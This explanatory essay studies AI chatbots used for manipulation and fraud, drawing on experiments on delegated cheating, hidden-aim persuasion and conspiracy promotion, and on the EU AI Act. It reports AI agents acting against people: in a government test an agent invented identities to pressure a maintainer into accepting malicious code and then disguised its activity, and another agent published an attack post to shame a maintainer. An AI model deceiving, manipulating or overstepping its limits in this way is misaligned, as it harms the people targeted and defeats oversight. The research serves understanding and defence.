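Lying about a die roll put almost no future dealings at risk, yet nearly everyone who reported the roll themselves was honest. Something other than reputation must have restrained them, though they had only a few cents to gain. Honesty fell furthest when people could get the machine to cheat without spelling out how. Köbis and colleagues explain that people feel uncomfortable seeing themselves as dishonest, and a vague instruction makes that discomfort easier to avoid. They had to score honesty differently for each method, so the size of the differences is less certain than their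 direction. A second experiment, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

The dial resembles how a company might instruct a sales chatbot. A manager who would never write "lie about the fund's past returns" might readily write "maximise sales of the fund" and not ask how the chatbot does it.

### How often people and models obey

The dial lets people avoid saying what they want. In a third experiment, 390 people had to write their instructions in ordinary language, both for a human agent and for a machine. They asked for some cheating about a quarter of the time, and no more often from machines than from people. Another 975 participants then acted as the human agents and earned money for following the instructions.

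Humans and the models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) behaved alike when told to report honestly. When the instructions called for full cheating, the humans complied about 25 to 40 per cent of the time and the models about 60 to 95 per cent. These ranges cover the die rolls and a fourth experiment, in which participants reported earnings and owed 35 per cent tax on them, which went to the Red Cross. The wording of the instructions doesn't explain the gap, because in the die-roll task the models still complied with instructions written for people, and many people still refused instructions written for models.

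In the tax experiment, people asked machines to cheat slightly more than human agents, wanting them to declare an average of 82.9 per cent of their income rather than 85.0 per cent. That difference is much smaller than the gap in compliance.

Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop the models from cheating. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the user's instructions helped more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. Such bans are hard to use against an adversarial chatbot, because its deployer won't add them and the model's maker would have to foresee each kind of lie to ban it.

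These experiments are only a partial guide to manipulation, because nobody had to persuade a victim and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Some newer models are harder to misuse. GPT-6.1-sol, for example, rarely pushed the hidden goal in the customer-assistant tests by Jiang and colleagues. But if one model refuses, a deployer can try another. Köbis and colleagues found that people who chose an agent by its record preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

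The results have little relevance to people who have already chosen a life of fraud. They have overcome their shame, and gangs get around the problem of unwilling accomplices by forcing trafficked workers to take part under threat of violence. The results are more relevant to people who would cheat if they could avoid doing it personally, or could find someone to do it for them. An AI could turn some of these people into manipulators.

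### Which AI systems have nothing to lose

A human fraudster can discard a name as easily as a chatbot can, and in the scam compounds several workers may take turns playing the same person. Reputation therefore hardly distinguishes an anonymous human from an anonymous chatbot. Premise 7 is strongest when it compares an untraceable chatbot with a salesman or adviser who works under his own name.

A company may have more to lose from a lie by its branded assistant than a human adviser has from his own, because the assistant speaks to every customer under one name. Suppose a company has a million customers, each worth £900 to it, and news of a single lie would drive away 1 per cent of them. That news would cost the company £9 million. Even if only one lie in 10,000 became news, each lie would cost the company £900 on average, more than three times the £270 that restrained the adviser.

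Chatbots make things up by accident, so the company can call a deliberate lie a malfunction, an excuse the adviser lacks. Reputation also restrains only behaviour that customers would resent. If a companion app keeps lonely people talking for hours by flattering them, many of them may recommend it to their friends.

Records are another restraint. A company that runs a chatbot usually keeps logs of what the chatbot said, and the firm that supplies the model may keep them too. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A manager can instruct a salesman in private without leaving a record, whereas a chatbot's instructions exist as text. However, the company running the chatbot may control the logs and can delete them.

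Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no outside supplier sees the conversations. They can also train it further until it stops refusing. But open weights alone do not make a model obedient. In the cheating experiments, Llama 3.3, the only open-weight model, carried out 79 per cent of the fully dishonest die-roll instructions, while the other three models carried out 98 per cent.

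| Kind of system | Whose reputation suffers if a lie comes out | Who else might notice or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant under a company's own name | The company's | Staff, customers who compare notes, the model's supplier |
| Anonymous chatbot on a commercial model | Nobody's, though the deployer may lose an account | The model's supplier, the platform where it chats |
| Anonymous chatbot on an open-weight model | Nobody's | The platform where it chats |
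| Covert persona run by a company or state | The sponsor's, if someone traces it | Insiders who talk, the platform where it chats |

An aim that a system acquires in training does not fit neatly into any of these rows. Concern for its reputation gives the maker a reason to find and remove such an aim, but does not restrain the system during a conversation unless training has also made the system avoid embarrassing its maker.

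### False identities in a government test

In July 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps without supervision, lied to a real person though nobody had told it to. This happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models for dangerous abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the agents in the test had to solve a cyber-security challenge. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do.

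In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, then invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

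The agent treated its names much as a fraudster does. It attended to how they looked only while that could help it win approval, and it could replace them with almost no effort. But the test conditions were unusual. Some of the instructions mistakenly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits, and nobody had told it to leave real people alone. AISI is also unsure how far the agent understood that the maintainer was real. The incident shows that a model can turn to this kind of deception to pursue an ordinary goal, but ten runs out of 122 don't show how often it would happen in normal use.

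The maintainer had been dealing with people who did not exist, but a public body, AISI, was behind them and had to explain itself. AISI took responsibility and, within about an hour of the alert, stopped the tests and shut off the agents. It later worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users affected. It has promised live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and it plans an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

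### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The other incident had no such body behind it. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Willison (2026) recounts that in February 2026 Shambaugh rejected a code change from an account that was clearly an AI agent. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him. Shambaugh's own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. Shambaugh had a reputation to lose, but the agent wrote under a made-up name, "MJ Rathbun".

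The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously. The operator called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it. The operator's messages to the agent were mostly five to ten words long, and were often instructions to answer people without asking first. A file describing the agent's personality included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down, and not to be nasty. It contained none of the tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training.

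Shambaugh thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. Nobody can settle the matter without records of the operator's conversations with the agent. The operator had switched between models from several suppliers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

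The operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared. The agent published an apology and eventually went quiet at Shambaugh's request. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's identity but did not share them because he did not want to start a witch hunt. The operator's reputation therefore suffered very little, and nobody took responsibility for the attack under their own name.

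Both agents pressured a maintainer to accept code, and both failed. They differed in whether anyone could find the person or organisation that had launched them.

### Whether law can replace reputation

A legal penalty adds a second cost to the model. A lie now pays when:

gain from the lie > chance of exposure × value of the future dealings lost + chance of punishment × penalty

The European Union's AI Act contains two rules that bear on adversarial chatbots. The first is a ban on harmful manipulation. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, guidance from a German regulator, lists four conditions that must all hold:

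1. Someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have the aim or the effect of seriously distorting people's behaviour.
4. They cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, because a manipulative effect is enough. It can therefore cover a system that learned to manipulate in training. A chatbot whose lies cost the teacher £40,000 would probably meet all four conditions. A companion chatbot that recommends a restaurant because the owner paid would probably not meet the last, because a disappointing dinner is not significant harm.

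The second rule, described in the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, requires a chatbot's provider (the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name) to design it so that people know from the start that they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Breaking this rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

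If such a notice also named the deployer, it could restore some reputational risk, whether or not it helped people resist manipulation. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2026 partly provide for this. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, under them an autonomous agent should disclose on whose behalf it is acting and repeat this at key steps. If the agent that attacked Shambaugh had done so, its operator might have supervised it more closely.

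The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, but authorities could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, when the duty to disclose also took effect. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the EU's AI Office handles chatbots whose provider also made the underlying model, along with those built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most others, including a small firm's chatbot built on another company's model. Many countries were slow to prepare. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that in March, seven months after the deadline for naming national contact points, only eight of the 27 member states appeared on the Commission's list.

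Early enforcement has focused on companies that are easy to find. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August the AI Office sent makers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information, which covered security, outside testing, monitoring and training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

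The Act makes a chatbot's provider responsible for telling people that it is an AI, so a deployer who rents the chatbot from someone else does not have that duty. The ban on manipulation covers use as well as sale, and a company that has contractors run the system is still responsible as a deployer. But the European Commission explains that the Act leaves out personal, non-professional use, so a hobbyist's "social experiment" like the one that led to the attack on Shambaugh might fall outside it, even in the EU. Someone who regularly makes money from a chatbot counts as a professional, so the Act would formally cover a fraudster.

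A fine also doesn't repay the victim. To recover her savings, the teacher would need a claim against someone she can name who still has money. Victims of a different AI harm have a more direct route. An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that individuals can complain to the authorities or go straight to court. But a court order helps little if nobody can identify the defendant.

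Penalties work best on deployers with a reputation to protect. Suppose a company would gain €1 million by passing its chatbot off as a person. A €15 million fine would deter it if the chance of paying is above one in 15. If an anonymous fraudster has a one in 1,000 chance of being caught, the same fine costs him €15,000 on average, which is less than he would take from the teacher alone, and he could never pay it in full. He is more likely to be stopped by a business that his scheme depends on, such as the supplier of his model, the messaging service that carries his chatbot's messages or the bank that handles her transfer. Regulators can find these businesses, which have names and customers to protect.

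## How well people protect themselves when an AI lies or hides its aim

When neither reputation nor law stops a liar, people have to rely on their own judgement. In several experiments, chatbots with a hidden aim changed people's choices and beliefs, usually without most people noticing. But few of these experiments included a human liar, so most can't show whether people resist humans any better. In one that did, an AI's false claims succeeded about twice as often as ordinary people's.

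### How people decide whom to believe

Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people have a set of mental abilities for guarding against misinformation. If listeners usually lost out by believing others, they would have stopped listening, and human communication would not have survived. People therefore judge whether the speaker is competent and means well, and they check the message against what they already believe.

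In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Hugo Mercier argues that people are less gullible than we often suppose, and that most propaganda and advertising changes few minds. He thinks people who are too tired or distracted to weigh a message tend to fall back on their existing view. If he is right, a tireless persuader can't change someone's mind simply by wearing them down.

The retired teacher has at least five defences against the fraudster who wants her savings:

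- She can ask what he stands to gain.
- She can check whether his promises are plausible, for instance by comparing the fund's returns with what her bank pays.
- She can look for cues such as hesitation or a story that changes.
- She can argue back and see how well he answers.
- She can ask somebody else, such as her son.

A chatbot could weaken several of these defences. It has no obvious commission to earn, and the user doesn't see the deployer who profits. It can answer every doubt within seconds with a plausible detail. It reveals nothing through its face or voice, but neither does a fraudster who only types, and Mercier considers demeanour a poor guide to lying anyway. Asking somebody else is a harder defence for it to weaken, unless the user goes to the chatbot for that second opinion.

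### A shopping assistant with a hidden sponsor

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether shoppers notice a chatbot's motives. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and the readers expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly picked one in five of the displayed books as "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Four of the five conditions used a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models.

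| Condition | What participants saw | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | A search page with sponsored books at the top, unlabelled | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement | A chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | The same chatbot, told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
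| Chat, persuasion, explicit | The persuading chatbot, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, persuasion, subtle | A chatbot told to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books people named as promoted that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias. In the basic persuasion condition, 22.3 per cent of people reported some bias and about 80 per cent of the books they named were sponsored, which multiply to give the 17.9 per cent in the table. The score is low mainly because most people never became suspicious; those who did could usually tell which books the chatbot was pushing.

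Chatting made little difference until the chatbot tried to persuade. When it only placed sponsored books first, 26.8 per cent of people picked one, compared with 61.2 per cent when it tried to persuade them. If 26.8 per cent would have picked a sponsored book anyway, the chatbot redirected nearly half of the rest. When it hid its intent, it redirected about a fifth, because it had to give up some of its more effective techniques to avoid notice.

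Checking whether the models' claims were plausible would not have helped people much, because the models rarely invented facts. They wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others, and they added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. The more they disparaged the alternatives in a conversation, the more likely it was to end with a sponsored choice. This is a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics, but it suggests that a chatbot can steer people mainly by describing the alternatives without enthusiasm.

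The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the true reduction could be as large as about 12 points, and the comparison is between two experiments run a few weeks apart. Still, more than half of the people who received the warning chose a sponsored book.

The choice of book mattered little to most participants. About two-thirds took a dollar when offered it instead of their book, which cost $7.40 on average. The sponsored books were also no worse than the others, since the software had picked them at random. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books the chatbot had promoted, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions, which is roughly one in seven of those who had wanted to keep it. Someone choosing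 where to put £40,000 has far more reason to wonder who is paying the adviser. The experiment had no human salesperson, so it doesn't show whether shoppers would have seen through one more easily.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

A fuller warning worked much better in a political experiment. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) asked 1,500 British adults to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They chose policies on which AI had been fairly persuasive before. The chatbot's instructions were to persuade people with facts and not reveal that goal. One group received no notice, a second saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim.

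Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, by 13.1 with the label and by 6.3 with the label and instructions. The label probably failed because, even without it, 98 to 99 per cent of participants knew they had been talking to an AI. The EU's duty to disclose, which took effect a few days after the experiment, requires only this kind of information.

People who saw the instructions found the conversation more manipulative and said they argued back more. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group without a notice. Knowing the motive probably prompted them to look for weaknesses in the argument, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't confirm this because they asked about arguing back only after measuring the change in attitude.

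It is unclear why this notice halved persuasion when the warning to shoppers had so little effect. The political notice described the speaker and quoted an instruction to conceal something, while a "Sponsored" label describes a product. People also tend to have policy opinions they want to defend, and few are as attached to a novel they haven't read.

The result suggests that people can use information about a chatbot's motives but don't infer those motives on their own. All three groups talked to the same chatbot, and the two that had not seen its instructions were persuaded about twice as much as the group that had. An adversary won't publish its instructions, and a dishonest deployer could publish false ones.

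Half of the effect remained even with full disclosure. *The ethics of psychological manipulation in adversarial conversational AI* (Aboshi, Thomas and Moshfeghi, 2025) uses the term "recognition-behaviour gap" for when people identify a manipulative strategy but fail to protect themselves. The shoppers who chose sponsored books despite the labels may be an example. But a warned person can also decide that an argument is sound or that a book looks good, so people who follow a chatbot after a warning haven't always failed to protect themselves.

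### Harmful choices about money and feelings

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a situation closer to the teacher's by giving 233 people hypothetical problems, each with one good option and three that would harm the person choosing. In the financial problems, the harmful options included a product that did not exist and one that would make the buyer dependent on it. In the emotional problems, which concerned matters such as personal conflicts, they included withdrawing and blaming oneself.

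Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent, and then rated the options again. One agent tried to help the participants. A second secretly promoted a harmful option, and a third did the same with a list of established psychological tactics.

In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option about 60 per cent of the time after talking to either manipulative agent. For the helpful agent, the rate is 35.8 per cent in the paper's summary but 28.3 per cent in its results section. In the emotional problems, the rates were about 42 per cent with the manipulative agents and 12.8 per cent with the helpful one. Since roughly three in ten people switched to a bad financial option even when the agent was trying to help, those problems must have been confusing, and confused people are easier to mislead.

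The list of tactics made no detectable difference to how many people switched, but it may have made the agent's ulterior motive easier to notice. In the financial problems, 28.9 per cent of people whose agent had the tactics mentioned signs of such a motive, compared with 13.2 per cent of those with the simpler manipulative agent. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about motives directly, so others may have had doubts they didn't mention. Between 76 and 87 per cent of participants still called the manipulative agents helpful.

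Google DeepMind's investment experiment was one of nine studies with a total of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The health studies asked people to choose between two invented food supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects. A hidden aim helped the AI much less in these studies than in the investment experiment. When Akbulut and colleagues told the chatbot only which supplement to promote, it was worse than written cards at strengthening a preference people already had. When they also told it to use manipulative cues, it was better than the cards at reversing a preference.

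People may be more careful about what they swallow than about an imaginary investment. The health cards also contained invented reviews from other users, which may have been hard to outweigh. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so the success of a hidden aim depends heavily on the subject and the audience. Neither team compared the AI with a human manipulator.

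### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Checking plausibility ought to protect people best when a claim conflicts with well-known facts. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed that talking to an AI could weaken belief in conspiracy theories. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes how the chatbot asked people for their reasons and replied with respectful counterarguments. This encouraging result suggested that evidence could change the minds of people others had given up on, but it left open whether the evidence had to be true.

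*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which a total of 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. Automated fact-checking classed about nine in ten of the theories as false. The table gives the average change in belief on a 0–100 scale.

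| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

The AI was not consistently better at shifting average belief when it argued for the truth. In the first two studies, people thought the chatbot promoting the theory had better arguments and more new information than the one debunking it, although an analysis of all four studies favoured the debunker. The participants had chosen theories they already found partly credible, and a firm sceptic would presumably be harder to convince.

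People seem to respond to anything that looks like evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that had to argue against conspiracy theories without evidence was about seven points less effective than usual, while halving the length of its replies made no detectable difference. A dishonest chatbot can make up evidence, but it can also mislead people with accurate claims. In the study with standard GPT-4o, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points. The AI could choose suggestive facts and leave out their context, and checking each fact would not have revealed the omission.

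People did show some vigilance. When GPT-4o had no safeguards, 16 per cent of the people it argued out of a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those it argued into one. People were also more cautious in public than in private. In the last study, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. The proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 points after an AI argued against it. It rose by only 8.8 points after Claude argued for it, which was not statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people fear looking foolish if they share something false. That caution would slow the spread of a lie, but it wouldn't protect the teacher, because she can transfer her savings without telling anyone.

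One model, GPT-5.2, argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of the conversations where it was instructed to support it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

### How well corrections work

After each pro-conspiracy conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first study, belief then fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant was 49 per cent sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Standard GPT-4o raised that to 99 per cent with invented evidence, and the correction brought it down to 10 per cent.

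This is strong evidence that people don't keep a false belief just because a chatbot has given them good-sounding reasons for it. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the correction came immediately, from researchers who admitted the deception, and the second AI knew exactly what the first had said. In ordinary life, someone has to suspect the lie before anyone can correct it. A correction also can't recover money the victim has already sent.

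A person with doubts could paste the conversation into another chatbot and ask what is wrong with it. The conspiracy studies suggest that an honest model could do this reasonably well, because GPT-4o debunked the theories about as well as before when researchers told it to use only accurate arguments. However, the second chatbot must not have a hostile aim of its own. Even when told to use only accurate arguments, GPT-4o still argued for the theory in about 85 per cent of the conversations in which researchers asked it to. None of the experiments tested whether people would seek such a check on their own, or which chatbot they would believe if the first had warned them that the second was unreliable. Help from an AI also may not teach people to spot falsehoods without it, since *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* found no lasting improvement in their own ability to tell true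 from false.

### Whether people argue back

An AI could also benefit if people don't bother to argue with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments where participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Tomaino told some that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view.

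People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said that an AI is hard to persuade, because it has no real opinions or because its makers fixed its opinions in advance. Tomaino concludes that participants saw little point in trying to persuade it, so they put less effort into defending their own position and became more open to the other one.

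If this holds more widely, a fraudster's chatbot might do better by admitting that it is an AI than by posing as a person. But other studies found no such advantage. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Most readers who saw a label believed it. The messages changed support by 9.7 points on average. Those labeled as AI-written changed it by a point less than those labeled as human-written, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

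Those readers could not reply to the author, so the study could not detect the lack of argument that Tomaino describes. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier work by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations, too, were about equally persuasive whether people believed their partner was an AI or a human. That study was about conspiracy beliefs, where the AI had plenty of evidence to offer. Evidence matters less in a debate about when to exercise, so people's willingness to argue may matter more. Tomaino's effect may also be small, since his account gives its direction but not its size.

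The labelling results suggest that people's general distrust of AI will not protect them. Gallegos and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred human writing in news, health messages and appeals for donations, partly because they trusted AI less. Yet labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive. Older readers may be an exception, as they responded about three points less to messages labelled as AI-written than to those labelled as human-written.

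Distrust provided some protection in the conspiracy experiments, where people who trusted AI less changed their beliefs less in either direction. Frequent users of AI were also harder to persuade, perhaps because they had seen it make mistakes. Both results are correlations. Distrust can also protect people by keeping them from starting a conversation, but none of these experiments could measure that effect because everyone was paid to take part.

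### Human and AI advisers who give wrong answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct comparison. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The first four discussions gave the adviser a track record, and the fifth tested how much participants relied on the adviser. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade participants of whichever answer it was assigned, and allowed it to say false things.

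Three experiments with students used only AI advisers. In the third, the AI ended by arguing against an answer that the student had got right and was, on average, 95 per cent sure of. When students were told the correct answer after each discussion, an AI that had been wrong four times talked 21 per cent of them out of their answer, while one that had been right four times persuaded 67 per cent. Without that feedback, the AI with the bad record persuaded 48 per cent and the one with the good record 38 per cent, but the difference was not significant.

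People can therefore learn to distrust a chatbot, but they need somebody to tell them when it is wrong. The teacher would not get that help in time, because she would find out whether the fund was sound only when she tried to withdraw her money. An adversary can also exploit this learning by giving good advice until people trust it enough to believe a lie about something important.

Students often suspected that something was wrong without acting on it. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, they rated an AI that had always been wrong as less accurate than one that had always been right, but then followed the two almost equally often (89 and 90 per cent). Even with feedback, students whose adviser was always wrong noticed the errors but thought an honest mistake about as likely as deliberate deception.

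The fourth experiment added human advisers, online workers in the same study. Like the AI, they argued for assigned answers, though they had initially rejected about half of those answers themselves. Everyone they advised received feedback, and every adviser had been right in either all four earlier discussions or two of them. In the last discussion, the adviser disagreed with the participant and was right half the time.

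A good record helped the AI far more than it helped human advisers. GPT-5 persuaded 90 per cent of participants after a perfect record and 55 per cent after a mixed one. Human advisers persuaded 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants thus penalised an unreliable AI more than an unreliable person, the opposite of what would be expected if AI had stopped people from using an adviser's record to protect themselves.

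Participants could also have protected themselves by noticing which answers were false. The following table compares the results with those of the earlier quiz by Liu and colleagues, in which human and AI persuaders argued for right and wrong answers.

| Experiment | Persuader | Success with true answers | Success with false answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Online workers | 65% | 33% | 32 points |
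| | GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 points |
| Liu and colleagues | Online workers paid for success | 85.1% | 35.4% | 49.7 points |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 42.9 points |

The success rates are not comparable between the experiments, because only Jones and colleagues chose questions on which the participant had already disagreed with the adviser. Within each experiment, the AI's false answers succeeded more often than the humans' did. The gap in success rate between true and false answers, which shows how well people told them apart, was also smaller for the AI in both experiments. People may therefore be worse at telling true answers from false ones when an AI gives them. But in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the difference between the AI's gap and the humans' gap was not statistically significant, so the AI may simply have been more persuasive whatever it argued for.

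The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human ones, so its advantage may again come from throughput. The experiment also favoured the AI because the team had dropped the six questions on which it had most often given in to participants in earlier experiments.

The human advisers were less successful at promoting false answers they did not believe. They succeeded with 43 per cent of those they had originally chosen themselves, but only 26 per cent of those they had rejected. People may argue badly for what they think is wrong, which would hold back amateurs more than a practised fraudster. Or the rejected answers may have been easy for anyone to reject.

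### Which defences allow a comparison

Only some of the teacher's five defences, along with learning from an adviser's record, have faced human and AI persuaders in the same experiment.

| Defence | Comparison of humans with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judging motives | Ratings of advisers by participants | No clear difference in how deceptive people thought humans and AI were |
| Checking plausibility | True and false answers from both | AI's false answers succeeded more often; unclear whether people were worse at telling them from true ones |
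| Learning from a track record | Reliable and unreliable advisers of both kinds | Affected trust in AI, but not clearly trust in humans |
| Reading cues | None that isolates it | Unknown |
| Arguing back | The same AI behind both identities | Less arguing with a supposed AI in Tomaino's studies |
| Asking somebody else | None | Unknown |

The romance-scam trial by Gressel and colleagues comes closest to testing cues. The AI passed as human despite its lapses, but the participants were not trying to find an impostor, and the human partner was also lying about who he was.

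Tomaino's experiments isolate the effect of what people believe about their partner. They don't measure how people respond to a real human, so they can't show whether the teacher would argue more with the fraudster himself, whose replies would differ from the chatbot's.

Asking somebody else may be the most useful defence, but the experiments mostly prevented it. Google DeepMind did not let participants leave the browser window, Salvi and colleagues asked shoppers not to search the web, and Jones and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted looking things up. These rules make the results easier to interpret, but they also mean the experiments tested people on their own. The teacher could ring her son or her bank before transferring £40,000, whether a man or a machine had recommended the fund. Either manipulator would have an interest in talking her out of that call, and no experiment has compared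 how often humans and AIs would succeed.

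## What follows when one system talks to millions at once

Most experiments on AI persuasion study one person talking to one persuader. An adversarial AI could be more dangerous because of its scale and simultaneity. It can hold many conversations cheaply, but this matters only if people are willing to talk, and getting them to do so is the main expense. Because a single system holds all the conversations at once, one instruction, lesson or fault can affect every one of them. A few effects of this simultaneity have appeared in real campaigns, but most are still predictions.

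### One day's conversations

At 14 minutes each, the median length in the attitude experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a canvasser can hold 30 conversations in a seven-hour day. Suppose an AI holds 100,000. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 points on average and the AI by about 12.8, so their daily totals are:

canvasser: 30 × 6.9 = 207 points

AI: 100,000 × 12.8 = 1,280,000 points

The AI's total is about 6,200 times larger. Persuasiveness accounts for a factor of 1.9 and reach for a factor of 3,300, so even an AI half as persuasive as the canvasser would have a total about 1,700 times larger.

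The two effects come from experiments, but the figure of 100,000 is an assumption, and the result depends almost entirely on it. To reach that figure, 100,000 people a day would each have to talk to the AI for 14 minutes. If only 300 do, the AI's total is about 19 times the canvasser's. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that conversations this long are hard to get outside a paid survey. Both totals also count the shift immediately after the conversation, most of which fades within months.

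A persuader can reach many people without talking to them all at once. At 30 conversations a day, 240 days a year, one canvasser would hold 100,000 conversations in about 14 years, and 3,333 canvassers would hold about that many in a day. But the lone canvasser would reach some people years after others, and the 3,333 would each have their own habits and scruples.

### The cost of reaching people

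People have to receive a message before they can accept it, and most experiments skip the first step by paying people to take part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) studied both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They first ran two survey experiments, with 10,417 people in total, comparing chatbots running on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with videos arguing for the same policies. Neither was consistently more persuasive. In the first experiment, the chatbot and the video each raised support for cheaper college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later.

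The team then tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot: adverts on Meta's platforms, similar adverts that offered a dollar for a conversation, and Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. If each conversation has a lasting effect of 5 points, 20 conversations produce one extra supporter. At $3.68 a conversation, that supporter costs about $74.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter | Estimated reach |
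|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | $100 | 42 million viewers a month; 21,000 votes |
| Chatbot, through Meta adverts | $3.68 | $74 | Not estimated |
| Chatbot, through Meta adverts offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | 57,000 votes if 130 million adults see the advert |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | 110,000 American users; 5,500 votes |

Running the model accounted for only about 5 cents of the $3.68. The rest paid for adverts to get people to start talking. If running the model became free, each extra supporter would cost only a dollar less.

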